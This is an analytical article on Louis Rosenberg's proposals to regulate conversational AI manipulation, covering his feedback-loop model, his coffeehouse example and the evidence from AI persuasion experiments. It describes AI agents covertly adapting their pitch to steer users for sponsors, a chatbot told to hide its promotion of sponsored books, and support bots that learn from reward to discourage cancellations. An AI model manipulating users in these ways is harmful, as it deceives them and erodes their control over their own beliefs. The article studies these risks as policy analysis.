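# Louis Rosenberg's regulatory proposals against conversational AI manipulation

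## What danger are Rosenberg's proposals meant to prevent?

Louis Rosenberg is an American engineer and entrepreneur who wants governments to regulate conversational agents, meaning AI systems that hold a dialogue with a person by text, voice or simulated face. In *AIs Are Not Jobsian Bicycles of the Mind*, Rosenberg (2026) accepts that fake articles and deepfake videos are risks, but considers them much less dangerous than a system that watches how a person responds and adjusts its pitch accordingly. He calls this danger the AI manipulation problem. His proposed rules, which range from disclosure requirements to bans, are mostly meant to prevent it.

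Rosenberg trained as a mechanical engineer at Stanford. In the early 1990s, at a US Air Force laboratory, he built one of the first working augmented reality systems, which merge computer-generated objects into a person's view of a real place. VentureBeat's *Louis Rosenberg, Unanimous A.I* lists his later companies as Immersion Corporation (virtual reality), Outland Research (augmented reality) and Unanimous AI, which he now runs. Unanimous AI works on "swarm intelligence" software, which networked groups of people use to deliberate and forecast together, and his recent research adds AI agents to those group conversations. He therefore works in the industry he criticizes and has a commercial interest in conversational software.

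Rosenberg also once designed something close to what he now warns about. *The Manipulation Problem* (Rosenberg, 2023) cites a June 2005 patent application on conversational advertising, in which an agent promotes a product by talking with the person it targets. The full application, *Methods and Apparatus for Conversational Advertising* (Rosenberg, 2006), starts from a complaint that advertisers pay for television without knowing whether anyone watches the commercials, since viewers leave the room or fast-forward. Rosenberg proposes an automated agent that talks with the viewer about a product such as a car. Software measures how actively the viewer takes part, and the viewer earns credits to spend on films, television or music. The software counts the viewer's words and questions, checks whether the answers make sense, and, with a camera, detects whether the viewer smiles at a joke or nods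 at a question.

The application presents as selling points several features that Rosenberg later warned about. The agent's voice and looks depend on a profile that can include income, political affiliation, medical conditions and temperament. For example, an elderly man from rural Texas hears a slow Texan voice, while a young woman from New York hears a fast local one. The system can also record which appearance, tone or "conversing strategy" keeps a user engaged, and use it more often afterwards. This is close to a persuasion profile, a stored record of which arguments and styles work on a particular person. Rosenberg now wants regulators to restrict such records. The 2006 design left users some control. In some versions they see the likely reward and the time required before agreeing to take part, and in many they can leave at any moment. The scheme does not involve concealment, which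 is central to his later examples.

### The four steps and the thermostat

In the 2023 workshop paper Rosenberg breaks the AI manipulation problem into four steps:

1. The system directs some influence at an individual user.
2. It senses the user's reaction as it happens.
3. It adjusts its tactics to make them more persuasive.
4. It repeats the first three steps, so that the influence grows stronger as the exchange goes on.

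This is a feedback loop, in which a system measures the effect of its action and uses the measurement to choose the next one. Rosenberg explains it with a household thermostat. The owner sets a temperature, a thermometer measures the actual temperature, and the thermostat turns the heating on or off to close the gap. In control theory, the branch of engineering that studies such loops, this gap is the error, e = r − y, where r is the goal and y is the measurement. With the dial at 20 degrees and the house at 17, the error is 3, and the heating runs until the error is zero.

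Rosenberg keeps the diagram and puts a person where the house was.

| Part of the control system | Heated house | Targeted user |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The temperature on the dial | The influence objective: the belief or action that whoever deploys the agent wants to produce |
| Sensor | Thermometer | Microphones, cameras and software that read words, voice and face |
| Error | Gap between the set and actual temperature | Gap between the desired behavior and the behavior the sensors detect |
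| Controller | Thermostat | The conversational agent |
| Influence | Heat | Arguments, tone, appearance and timing |
| Controlled system | The house | The user |

The two cases differ most in who sets the goal. A homeowner sets the thermostat for his or her own comfort, but in the human case a sponsor or a government sets the goal, and the person being influenced may not know there is one.

In *Conversational Agents*, an article for the XR Guild, a professional body for people who work in virtual and augmented reality, Rosenberg imagines an agent spreading misinformation about a political candidate. The agent uses stored data to predict that one voter will respond to casual talk and emotional appeals, and another to formal language and logic. It opens the conversation accordingly, works out from the reply whether the voter's resistance is factual or emotional, and offers a counterpoint to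 match. The agent can do all this through text alone, so an ordinary chatbot poses the same danger once someone gives it the goal of influencing users. Voice and video give the agent more information about how the person is reacting.

The comparison is looser than the diagram suggests. A thermostat can directly measure the temperature it controls, but a conversational agent has to infer beliefs from what people say and show, and people often sound agreeable out of politeness. An argument can also backfire, unlike heat, which reliably warms a house. Rosenberg partly answers these objections by pointing out that controllers can be far more complex than a thermostat, such as the AI that steers self-driving cars through traffic. That makes the loop plausible, but it takes experiments to determine how much more persuasive it is than a good argument delivered the same way to everyone.

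The four steps don't mention lying either. A doctor who persuades a reluctant patient to take a medicine follows the same steps, and Rosenberg remarks that people usually call this process a conversation. So the harm has to come from something other than the loop itself. For Rosenberg, it is the loss of epistemic agency, a term he takes from philosophy for a person's control over their own beliefs. He argues that an AI agent that serves a hidden third party and holds most of the advantages can wear down that control, and that a population without it is vulnerable to propaganda.

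### The couple at the next table

For several years, Rosenberg has used the same scene to illustrate the loop. *The Metaverse as an AI-mediated Tool of Targeted Persuasion* (Rosenberg, 2023) sets it in a virtual coffeehouse. *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (Rosenberg, 2025) gives a fuller version, in which the coffeehouse is real and the customer wears augmented reality glasses.

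The customer is looking to buy a car, and a sponsor has paid the company behind the glasses for the right to target him. While he glances away, the software places a photorealistic couple at a nearby table, where they make small talk within earshot. The glasses track his gaze and face, and when he smiles slightly at a funny remark, the software infers that he is listening. The couple then starts talking about how pleased they are with their new car. They discuss performance if his focus sharpens when they mention the engine, and drop the sound system if his focus fades when they reach it. The customer never speaks, and he believes he is overhearing other people's conversation.

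Rosenberg calls these simulated people virtual spokespeople because they speak for a third party, such as an advertiser. The next stage, he says, is for one of them to talk directly to the customer.

The coffeehouse scene combines two wrongs, disguised advertising and the use of sensor feedback to persuade. It would be objectionable even without the sensors, because the man believes he is overhearing customers when he is hearing an advertisement. A company could do the same with two hired actors. The scene is therefore a better argument for disclosure than for the special danger of feedback. The XR Guild example, in which the agent probes a voter's resistance and responds to it, isolates the feedback more clearly.

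The sensing is also less reliable than it sounds. In the 2023 version, the customer's pupils dilate at the mention of horsepower, and the software interprets this as interest. In the later version, his pupils may contract at a provocative remark, and the software interprets that as engagement. Pupils also respond to light, so a working system would have to tell these causes apart, and Rosenberg's example doesn't address how.

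### Why a salesperson is not the same, in his view

In both the workshop paper and the XR Guild article, Rosenberg acknowledges the objection that this technique is old, since a human car dealer also watches the customer's face, hears the hesitation and tries another argument. He replies that software will be much better at it and will have all the advantages. In the 2025 chapter on augmented reality, he lists seven such asymmetries: familiarity, emotion, continuity, information, strategy, intelligence and authority.

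Familiarity and continuity are imbalances of information. The agent may have the user's age, education, politics and favorite teams on file, while the user knows nothing about the agent and draws false conclusions from its apparent age or background. The platform also learns from each encounter which tactics work on the user, even if the user believes each agent is a different character. Rosenberg says that neither imbalance has an equivalent among human salespeople. For familiarity this seems too strong, since a dealership with a good customer database has some of the same advantage. Continuity is much harder for human salespeople to match. A shopper who dislikes one dealer can start afresh with another, but a user who meets a new virtual spokesperson may be dealing with the same system, which has a full record of what failed last time.

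The emotional asymmetry arises because software can read a user's face in more detail than a person can. It can detect slight changes in blood flow under the skin and micro-expressions, which are facial movements too faint or too quick for a human observer. The user can't learn anything from the agent's smile, because a designer or an algorithm chose it for effect. Rosenberg adds that an agent's face could include some of the user's own features. He cites Stanford research in which viewers failed to notice that a political candidate's picture contained some of their features, and were 20% more likely to vote for that candidate.

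The other four asymmetries are claims about ability. An agent can pull up more facts than a listener can check during a conversation, and its developers can train it in negotiation and cognitive biases. Rosenberg also expects it to out-plan its user before long, and expects many users to defer to it once they believe it is smarter than they are. His evidence on planning is thin. He relies on DeepNash, a 2022 DeepMind system that learned to bluff human opponents in the board game Stratego and to sacrifice pieces for a later win. Unlike persuasion, Stratego has fixed rules and a clear winner. The XR Guild article cites stronger evidence, a 2024 experiment in which people debated GPT-4.

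Social media is the other obvious precedent. Rosenberg compares current influence campaigns to "buckshot" fired at broad groups, and conversational agents to "heat seeking missiles". In the metaverse paper, Rosenberg says that print and broadcasting send messages one way, while social media also collects data on its users, which allows advertisers to target sub-populations. An immersive or conversational medium does both in real time. This somewhat understates what social media can do. Feeds and advertising systems already track each user's clicks and change what comes next, which is a feedback loop by Rosenberg's own definition. An agent is faster and can compose its own messages, so it can answer the particular doubt a person has just voiced in its next sentence, while a feed can only pick another post.

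### From board games to smart glasses

Rosenberg's interest in the subject predates modern chatbots by some years. *Writings* lists an April 2016 article by Rosenberg for the website Futurism, "AI isn't Just About Intelligence, but Manipulating Humanity". Three months later, *Are we destined to be out-played by A.I.?* (Rosenberg, 2016) opened with an alien who lands in New York and challenges the best human player at the board game Go. The alien has spent years studying human matches, but humans have had no chance to study the alien. The same one-sided preparation underlies the familiarity asymmetry a decade later.

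So 2016 is a fair starting date for his public warnings about manipulation, but a less convincing one for his warnings to regulators. Both articles appeared on technology websites for general readers, and his research papers over the next five years dealt almost entirely with swarm intelligence. The papers he plainly wrote for policymakers came in 2022, including the conference paper *Regulation of the Metaverse: A Roadmap*. "Metaverse" was then the fashionable word for immersive virtual and augmented worlds, and Rosenberg expected virtual spokespeople to reach the public through headsets.

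By early 2023, ChatGPT let people hold a coherent conversation with a machine using only a keyboard, so Rosenberg recast his argument around conversational AI in general, with voices and lifelike faces expected to follow. In a May column for VentureBeat, *Why generative AI is more dangerous than you think*, he treated machines with a will of their own as a real but long-term danger, and argued that watermarks or detection software could identify fake content. In July, in *Worried About AI?*, he complained that regulators were overlooking conversational AI, and that the European Union's AI Act, then a draft, addressed it only marginally, for instance through limits on real-time biometric sensing. He also made a short film that year, *Privacy Lost*, to present his case to policymakers.

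Since 2025 his main concern has been wearable AI, such as glasses, earbuds, pins and pendants that see and hear what the wearer does. In another column, VentureBeat's *What if the real risk of AI isn't deepfakes — but daily whispers?*, he predicts that these products will be useful enough to make people without them feel disadvantaged, which will push everyone towards buying one. In the January 2026 essay he describes such a device as a prosthetic rather than a tool. A bicycle amplifies the rider's effort but leaves the rider to steer, whereas a wearable assistant takes in the wearer's behavior and sends back advice that alters it. The user therefore wears the sensor and controller of Rosenberg's old diagram all day. The same voice may give good directions and later give advice that serves a sponsor, and the wearer has no way to hear the difference.

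## What rules has Rosenberg proposed, and what would they forbid?

Rosenberg's first proposals were about virtual reality headsets and did not include his current main demand, a general ban on feedback loops. In a December 2021 column for VentureBeat, he asked governments to limit how long platforms keep behavioral data and to restrict advertising algorithms that read faces and vital signs. He also wanted companies to tell users when they are dealing with an "agenda-driven" AI agent. Rosenberg (2022) expanded the column into a four-part plan in *Regulation of the Metaverse*, written for a conference that March.

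In the plan, he first considers whether the market could solve the problem. Subscriptions would remove much of a platform's motive to monitor and manipulate its users, but he doubts that most people will pay. He thinks the history of social media counts against self-regulation, and he expects opting out to become as impractical as giving up the internet or a mobile phone. He therefore turns to government regulation.

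### The ban on feedback loops

In 2022 Rosenberg wanted agents that monitor emotions to be "highly regulated". He first called for a ban on the loop itself in the April 2023 workshop paper, and he has reworded the proposed ban several times since.

| Date | Text | What Rosenberg would ban | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Rosenberg, workshop paper | Platforms "closing the loop" around users for persuasive purposes, for example by tracking their emotional reactions | None stated |
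| July 2023 | CEPA article | AI systems using real-time human feedback to persuade, including what the user says | None stated |
| About 2024 (undated) | Rosenberg, XR Guild article | Real-time loops in which agents adapt their tactics to maximize impact (he would "restrict or ban" these) | None stated |
| 2025 | Rosenberg, augmented reality chapter | Real-time loops in which agents optimize their persuasive impact | None stated |
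| January 2026 | Rosenberg, essay | Closed-loop attempts to talk users into anything they did not explicitly ask for help with | Persuasion the user requested, in medical, health and educational uses only, with opt-in case by case |
| Early 2026 | VentureBeat column | Agents forming control loops around users | None stated |

The July 2023 wording matters most for ordinary chatbots. The workshop paper's only example is a ban on tracking emotions through the voice, the face or other biometrics. A text-only chatbot has no camera or microphone, so it could comply with that ban and still adjust its argument to every typed objection. Rosenberg's article for CEPA, a policy institute, also covers verbal reactions. That makes the rule much broader, since no software can hold a conversation without using what the other person says.

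Of Rosenberg's proposals, only the one in his January 2026 essay states exceptions. The one in his early 2026 column is the broadest and, read literally, would outlaw every chatbot. But the rest of that column is about persuasion for paying sponsors, so the broad wording is probably shorthand, and the January essay is a better guide to what he wants.

In *Agents of Manipulation*, a May 2024 column for VentureBeat, Rosenberg also says the "first big step" would be a ban, or very strict limits, on interactive conversational advertising, which he calls the "gateway drug" to conversational propaganda and misinformation. In January 2026 he wrote that outlawing conversational advertising entirely would be better than just making agents disclose their sponsors. This ban is narrower than the ban on loops. It would stop an agent from pitching a car for a sponsor, but it might not stop a government's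 agent from spreading propaganda, because Rosenberg has not said whether "advertising" includes political persuasion.

Rosenberg also has not said whether the ban would cover advertisements that appear next to a conversation. The Canadian internet law clinic CIPPIC quotes OpenAI's principle that advertisements in ChatGPT are separate from the answers, are clearly labeled and do not influence what the chatbot tells users. If OpenAI keeps to this, a ban on agents that pitch products would not cover these advertisements, because the agent itself isn't selling anything. CIPPIC's cynical reading is that the company will sell the best spots in the conversation and call it "relevance". To regulate that practice, a law would have to cover the choice of advertisement as well as the agent's words.

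Rosenberg's proposals have become stricter even as his tone has softened. In 2021 and 2022 he called for "aggressive" regulation but mostly asked for limits and notices. In a 2025 column for VentureBeat, he says he is no fan of overly aggressive regulation and wants "smart, narrow restrictions", but he proposes banning feedback loops outright and denying agents a great deal of personal data.

### Limits on data

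Rosenberg's data rules deal with platforms learning about users between conversations, which a ban on feedback loops within a conversation would not stop.

Rosenberg's 2022 plan would allow platforms to track users' movements, because they cannot show a convincing virtual world without doing so. It would forbid them from keeping the raw data, such as where users look and what they reach for, longer than the experience requires, though he gives no maximum period. Platforms would also have to tell the public what they track and how long they keep it. In the 2025 chapter he is stricter and says platforms should not be allowed to retain behavioral data at all.

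His position on emotional data has varied more. The 2022 plan asks regulators to "limit the scope" of advertising that responds to facial expressions, vocal inflections, posture, heart rate, breathing, pupil dilation and the skin's electrical response. It would also make platforms tell users when they track these signals for promotional purposes. Witt (2022), in *XR pioneer calls for metaverse regulation*, reports that Rosenberg went further in a conference talk at about the same time. There he wanted to ban tracking vital signs except for medical purposes, and said that artificial agents must not be capable of real-time emotional analysis. The written plan would instead have agents disclose whether they have access to such analysis, which implies that some will.

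In the XR Guild article, Rosenberg suggests banning the storage of persuasion profiles. This is his most precise data rule, because it targets only the information most useful for manipulation. But it would be easy to get around, because an assistant that keeps its past conversations can use them to work out again which arguments succeeded. Extending the ban to those conversations would take away the memory that makes an assistant useful.

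Rosenberg's broadest data rule, in his 2025 column, would deny agents access to data about a user's background, interests or personality "if such data can be used to sway you". Almost any fact about a user could be used that way. An assistant that books restaurants needs to know that its user is vegetarian, but the same fact would help it sell her a cookbook. A workable rule would have to restrict how the agent uses the information. Experiments are needed to test whether personal data makes an agent more persuasive.

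### Disclosure and human likeness

Rosenberg has asked for identity disclosure, a rule that users must be told they are talking with an AI. In the December 2021 column he limited the request to agents with an agenda, but he dropped that limit in the 2022 plan. There he wrote that platforms should, at a minimum, use "overt visual and audio cues" to identify any artificial agent a user is interacting with. He wrote that platforms should also indicate whether the agent has a promotional agenda and whether it can analyze the user's emotions. The plan applies only to virtual and augmented worlds, so it would not cover a phone call or a chat window on a website.

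Rosenberg has not proposed a general ban on AI systems posing as human. He came closest in the 2022 talk, where, in Witt's paraphrase, he said that artificial agents in the metaverse must be distinguishable from real people. The 2025 chapter proposes a narrower rule, that virtual spokespeople in virtual and augmented worlds must have a "distinct appearance" from human representatives. Neither rule would stop a text or telephone agent from claiming to be a person.

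Since 2023 Rosenberg has emphasized purpose disclosure more: telling users what an agent is trying to persuade them of, and for whom. Under the proposal in the 2025 chapter, virtual spokespeople would have to announce when they are delivering targeted promotional content and name the sponsor. Under the one in the 2025 column, agents would have to state their objectives "up front", whether the aim is to sell a car, win a vote or get a family doctor to prescribe a new drug. In the January 2026 column, the duty would apply whenever an agent speaks for a third party, and in the other early 2026 column, when the agent moves on to promotional content.

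A sales agent with a single purpose can declare that purpose at the start of a conversation. But a person who wears an AI assistant all day will have forgotten the notice from the setup screen by the time a sponsor's message arrives, so a warning when the assistant switches to promotion suits wearable devices better. Rosenberg probably means "third party" to include a company whose agent sells the company's own products, because in the January essay he also uses the phrase for the corporation that deployed the agent.

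Simulated objects would need labels too. In 2022 Rosenberg asked that every virtual product placement carry a visual cue and name the advertiser, and in 2025 he suggested that placed products could glow or shimmer. With these labels and the distinct appearance rule, the customer in his coffeehouse example would see at once that the couple at the next table was artificial.

The 2025 chapter adds a ban on copying the user's likeness, but Rosenberg gives two versions of it. In the body of the chapter, he would outlaw agents that copy the face, voice or gestures of the user or a family member for marketing, propaganda or disinformation. In the conclusion, he would ban any conversational agent from copying the user's facial features, vocal qualities, mannerisms or speech patterns for any purpose. The second version would forbid even a digital double that someone had ordered of himself.

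The wider version also conflicts with his position on mirroring, which means matching another person's speech rhythm, gestures or breathing to build rapport. He wants to regulate mirroring heavily but not ban it, because it could help tutors and personal assistants. But matching a pupil's speech rhythm is hard to distinguish from appropriating the pupil's speech patterns, so the same behavior by a tutor could be regulated under one passage and illegal under the other.

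### Three test cases

Three examples show how the January 2026 wording would work in practice.

Suppose a carmaker puts a sales agent on its website. A shopper asks which model fits three child seats and then balks at the price, so the agent switches from safety to monthly payments. The ban on loops applies because the shopper asked for a fact about seats and the agent is trying to close a sale. It would still apply if the shopper had explicitly asked for help with the decision by saying "help me choose a car", because selling cars is not a medical, health or educational use. Disclosing that the agent works for the carmaker would not exempt it either, because Rosenberg wants disclosure in addition to the ban.

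The carmaker could keep an agent that answers questions about seats, range and price, provided it did not change its pitch whenever the shopper hesitated, which a human dealer could still do. This rule is stricter than Rosenberg's own account of the harm would suggest. In the 2025 chapter he writes that using AI agents to upsell customers "is not a societal threat", and that his concern is the use of the same tactics for propaganda and disinformation.

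Rosenberg's proposals would allow an AI stop-smoking coach if the user has opted in, because he asked it to change his behavior and quitting is a health matter. The coach could detect that talk of lung disease makes him defensive, talk about the money he would save instead, and keep using whichever argument works. This follows all four steps of the AI manipulation problem, but at the user's request. If the coach recommended a sponsor's nicotine gum, it would have to disclose that it was speaking for a sponsor. If lawmakers banned conversational advertising, it couldn't promote the gum at all.

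The coach example also shows some gaps in the proposal. "Case-by-case" could mean that the user consents to each use or that a regulator approves each product. Rosenberg does not say what the coach should do when the user wants a cigarette and tells it to leave him alone. The user signed up for help at such moments, but an agent that keeps trying to persuade someone who has told it to stop is close to what Rosenberg fears. The list of permitted fields is a bigger problem. Someone who asks an agent to talk him out of impulse purchases has made as clear a request as the smoker, but household spending is not on the list. The rule would therefore override his decision, even though it is meant to protect people's control over their own decisions.

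The support bot is the hardest of the three cases. When a customer can't follow the instructions for resetting a router, the bot keeps rewriting them in simpler words until the router works. It is sensing the customer's reactions and adjusting its words to get him to do something. Although the customer asked for help, a literal reading would forbid this because technical support is not a medical, health or educational use. Rosenberg can't intend that. In May 2024 he wrote that regulators should protect the public without hindering positive uses, and he would presumably distinguish explaining something from "talking you into" it.

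Now suppose the same customer wants to cancel his contract. The bot explains the cancellation fee, detects irritation, rephrases and mentions a discount. It works the same way as before, and may use some of the same sentences, but the company now wants him to stay.

### Why the ban depends on purpose

The obvious objection to the ban is that every conversation involves adapting to replies, as Rosenberg partly concedes. A ban on all adaptation would eliminate conversational agents, so the law has to distinguish adaptation by its purpose, which is hard to prove.

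It is easier to prove in some cases than in others. The carmaker will have given its agent written instructions, set sales targets and perhaps signed a contract with a supplier. In the 2025 column, Rosenberg points out that most AI systems maximize a "reward function", a score they earn for achieving objectives. An investigator with access to the training records could check what the developer rewarded.

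The ban is difficult to apply when nobody wrote the purpose down. Suppose a developer trains the support bot to maximize customer retention. The bot may learn to discourage cancellations without being told to, and the developer may not know. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) examines this kind of unintended manipulation. It finds that definitions of manipulation variously depend on incentives, intent, covertness and harm, and that researchers have neither an agreed definition nor reliable ways to measure it. Rosenberg's January wording covers loops formed "with the goal of" persuading. If "goal" means the deployer's intention, the ban does not cover learned manipulation. The ban could cover the support bot if "goal" means whatever the training rewarded, but regulators would then need access to training records, which Rosenberg has not proposed.

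Despite this objection, regulators could plausibly enforce the ban against sales agents and paid political persuasion, where they can trace payments, but they would struggle with general-purpose assistants. Some of Rosenberg's more modest measures avoid most of this difficulty because an inspector can check whether a product feeds camera images to emotion-recognition software, or whether a sponsor paid for a message, without deciding the purpose of a whole conversation.

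Rosenberg has described the mechanism he wants to ban much more carefully than the law that would ban it. He defines the loop by its four steps, and he defines virtual spokespeople and virtual product placements, but he does not define persuasion, an explicit request or conversational advertising in terms a court could apply. In 2022 he placed the duty on the platform provider, while in 2026 he addressed the rules to "AI agents", although a law would have to bind a company or a person. None of his proposals names an enforcement agency, requires audits, sets a penalty or gives users a right to sue. It would be unfair to expect a draft bill from short essays and academic papers, but legislators would have to do most of this work themselves.

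### Controlling what AI systems learn

The law professor Martin Skladany has proposed a rule that largely avoids the question of purpose. In *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us*, Skladany (2025) wants lawmakers to keep research on human weaknesses out of AI training data. The banned material would include neuroscience and behavioral economics, such as studies of loss aversion (people's tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains) and of how the framing of a choice affects decisions. Skladany calls these exclusions "datarails", as opposed to guardrails, which limit what a finished model may output. Skladany argues that guardrails are unreliable because users keep finding ways around them, whereas developers can check a dataset before they use it.

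Skladany also says more than Rosenberg about enforcement. AI companies would have to document how they excluded the material and open a random sample of their training data to inspection. Governments would try to trick the models into revealing banned knowledge, and would pay outside hackers who succeeded. Like Rosenberg, Skladany would allow exceptions for medicine and education. Skladany's exceptions would be for specialized systems kept separate from other AI programs.

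Rosenberg often warns that developers will train agents in sales tactics and cognitive biases, and he implies that policy could prevent this, but his lists of measures include no rule against it. Skladany's proposal would cover some of that training, but it would also stop a general chatbot from drawing on the research when a student asks about loss aversion or a shopper asks how stores exploit it.

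It would also leave the feedback loop intact. Skladany concedes that a model might discover human weaknesses by itself from the way people communicate. An agent that can test its arguments on a user can discover them even more directly. The carmaker's agent can detect that this shopper relaxes when it quotes the price per month, without having been trained on papers about framing.

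## Does the evidence on AI persuasion support his rules?

Recent experiments support Rosenberg's claim that AI agents can out-persuade skilled people in conversation. They give much less support to his explanation that agents are persuasive because they read a person's reactions and adjust to them. Most of the agents seem to have won by supplying more facts, faster. His rules could leave most of the effect in place if they target the wrong mechanism.

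### Agents against debaters and canvassers

The hardest test so far is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by a team at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. The team ran four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, discussed it with an AI or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human.

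The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 percentage points more than the control conversation, and the AI moved it 4.6 points further. The AI also beat 19 professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by about 7p, and talking to the AI by about 21p.

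The researchers then looked for the source of the advantage. Debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took a minute and a half over each, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero. The debaters had by then spent eight hours studying and practicing against it. Under the same limits, the AI's checkable claims fell from about 37 to about 12 per conversation, and across all the human and AI groups, the number of such claims closely predicted how far opinions moved.

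The slowed AI could still read every reply and adapt to it. If adaptation were the main source of its advantage, it should have kept some of its lead, although its shorter messages also gave it less room to adapt. The result fits only one of Rosenberg's seven asymmetries well, which is that an agent can produce more facts than a listener can check. Participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

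Among people whom the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' was no longer detectable. But in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements.

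### Does the back-and-forth matter?

In his 2025 chapter, Rosenberg writes that every salesperson knows dialogue persuades a customer better than a brochure or a video. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. In part of this research, some participants read a 200-word persuasive message written by an AI, and others discussed the issue with an AI. Conversation was more persuasive by 2.9 points with GPT-4o and 3.6 points with GPT-4.5, gains of 41% and 52% over the message.

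That supports Rosenberg, but it doesn't show that feedback was the cause. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes, so participants who talked to the AI probably also got far more information than those who read 200 words.

Other experiments found less benefit from dialogue. Argyle and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no evidence that interaction or tailoring persuaded people much more than one generic message. In an experiment from *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), 903 people who believed a conspiracy theory first wrote down the theory and their reasons for believing it. Some then argued with an AI, some got a single message tailored to their reasons, and a control group chatted about something unrelated. The single message was also persuasive, even though the AI never saw how people reacted to it.

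In a companion experiment with 1,290 believers, Costello and colleagues removed or changed one feature of the conversation at a time. Halving the length of the replies or telling the AI to inform instead of persuade made little difference. Only forbidding the AI to use evidence and argument substantially weakened the effect.

### Personal data and the 81.7% figure

In the XR Guild article, Rosenberg answers the comparison with human salespeople by citing a Swiss experiment. He writes that people who debated GPT-4 had 81.7% higher odds of coming to agree more with their opponent than people who debated humans. The number is right, but he leaves out a condition that changes its meaning.

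In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) had 820 Americans argue assigned sides in short, structured debates against either a human or GPT-4. In half the setups, the opponent also received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants agreed more with their opponent after the debate were 81.7% higher than when they debated a human. Without it, the odds were 21.3% higher, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.31).

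An 81.7% increase in the odds is also smaller than it sounds, since it raises an even chance to about 65%. On the five-point agreement scale, people who debated the personalized GPT-4 moved an average of 0.14 points towards its side, while people who debated humans moved an average of 0.22 points away from their opponent's side.

So the result Rosenberg cites to show the power of conversational AI in general is evidence about personal data, and it supports his data rules more than his reply about salespeople. The 2026 contest with debaters and canvassers is better evidence for that reply. The Swiss design may also have understated what GPT-4 could do without personal data, because the researchers told it to write only one or two sentences at each stage, which left little room for facts.

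Larger experiments have since found that personal data adds little to persuasion. The *Levers* experiments tested three ways to personalize the model's arguments. One gave the model the participant's starting opinion and written reasons. The other two added nine demographic and political details and used all this information either to train the model or to help it choose its replies. Personalization added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point in any experiment. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.3 points.

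The wider literature on personalized messages is more mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment where messages tailored to as many as nine personal attributes did no better than a good generic message. It also describes work where messages matched to a reader's psychological profile were generally more persuasive, especially for traits such as openness. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) still calls the findings conflicting. Demographic facts seem to add very little to an agent's persuasiveness, and personality data may add somewhat more.

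An agent might learn more about how to persuade someone from ten failed attempts than from their age and political party, but neither the Swiss team nor the *Levers* team tested a persuasion profile built from a person's responses to earlier attempts.

### Covert influence on voters and shoppers

Rosenberg worries most about influence that people don't notice and that continues for weeks or years. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something close to this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that quietly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

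Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because people don't have to sit through a debate with a chatbot.

This is the most direct evidence against Rosenberg's fears about propaganda. One important limit is that the chatbot had to wait for users to raise its topic. Someone who mostly asks for recipes and help with emails would rarely do so, whereas the couple in Rosenberg's coffeehouse example bring up the car themselves. A chatbot that steered conversations towards its topic would have more chances to persuade users, but they would also be more likely to notice.

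Tadepalli (2026) argues more broadly in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the power seen in experiments has not shown up in the world. Covert campaigns are designed to escape notice, so this absence is weaker evidence than the field experiment. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also expects real-world influence to be harder than the experiments imply. Simon separates persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect, from manipulation, which deceives them. By that standard, most of these experiments measured persuasion rather than the manipulation Rosenberg wants to regulate.

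Shopping is different. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalog. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so a participant choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Afterwards, they asked participants whether the system had favored any books, and which ones. "Detection accuracy" is the share of the books a participant named that were sponsored, with zero for anyone who noticed no favoritism.

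| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showing sponsored books first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with "Sponsored" labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

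Concealment reduced the chatbot's success rate by about a third, which is consistent with the political finding that covert persuasion is weaker. But the concealed chatbot's rate was still nearly double the search engine's, and very few shoppers could tell it was trying to persuade them.

A chatbot that hardly moves political opinion might still sell so many books for several reasons. A voter often already has an opinion, perhaps tied to a party, and the chatbot has to overturn it. A reader browsing a catalog probably has no opinion about most of the titles and wants a recommendation. The reader also chooses immediately, so the influence doesn't have to last. Attitudes are also a poor guide to behavior. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured both and found that an AI's effects on the two can be uncorrelated.

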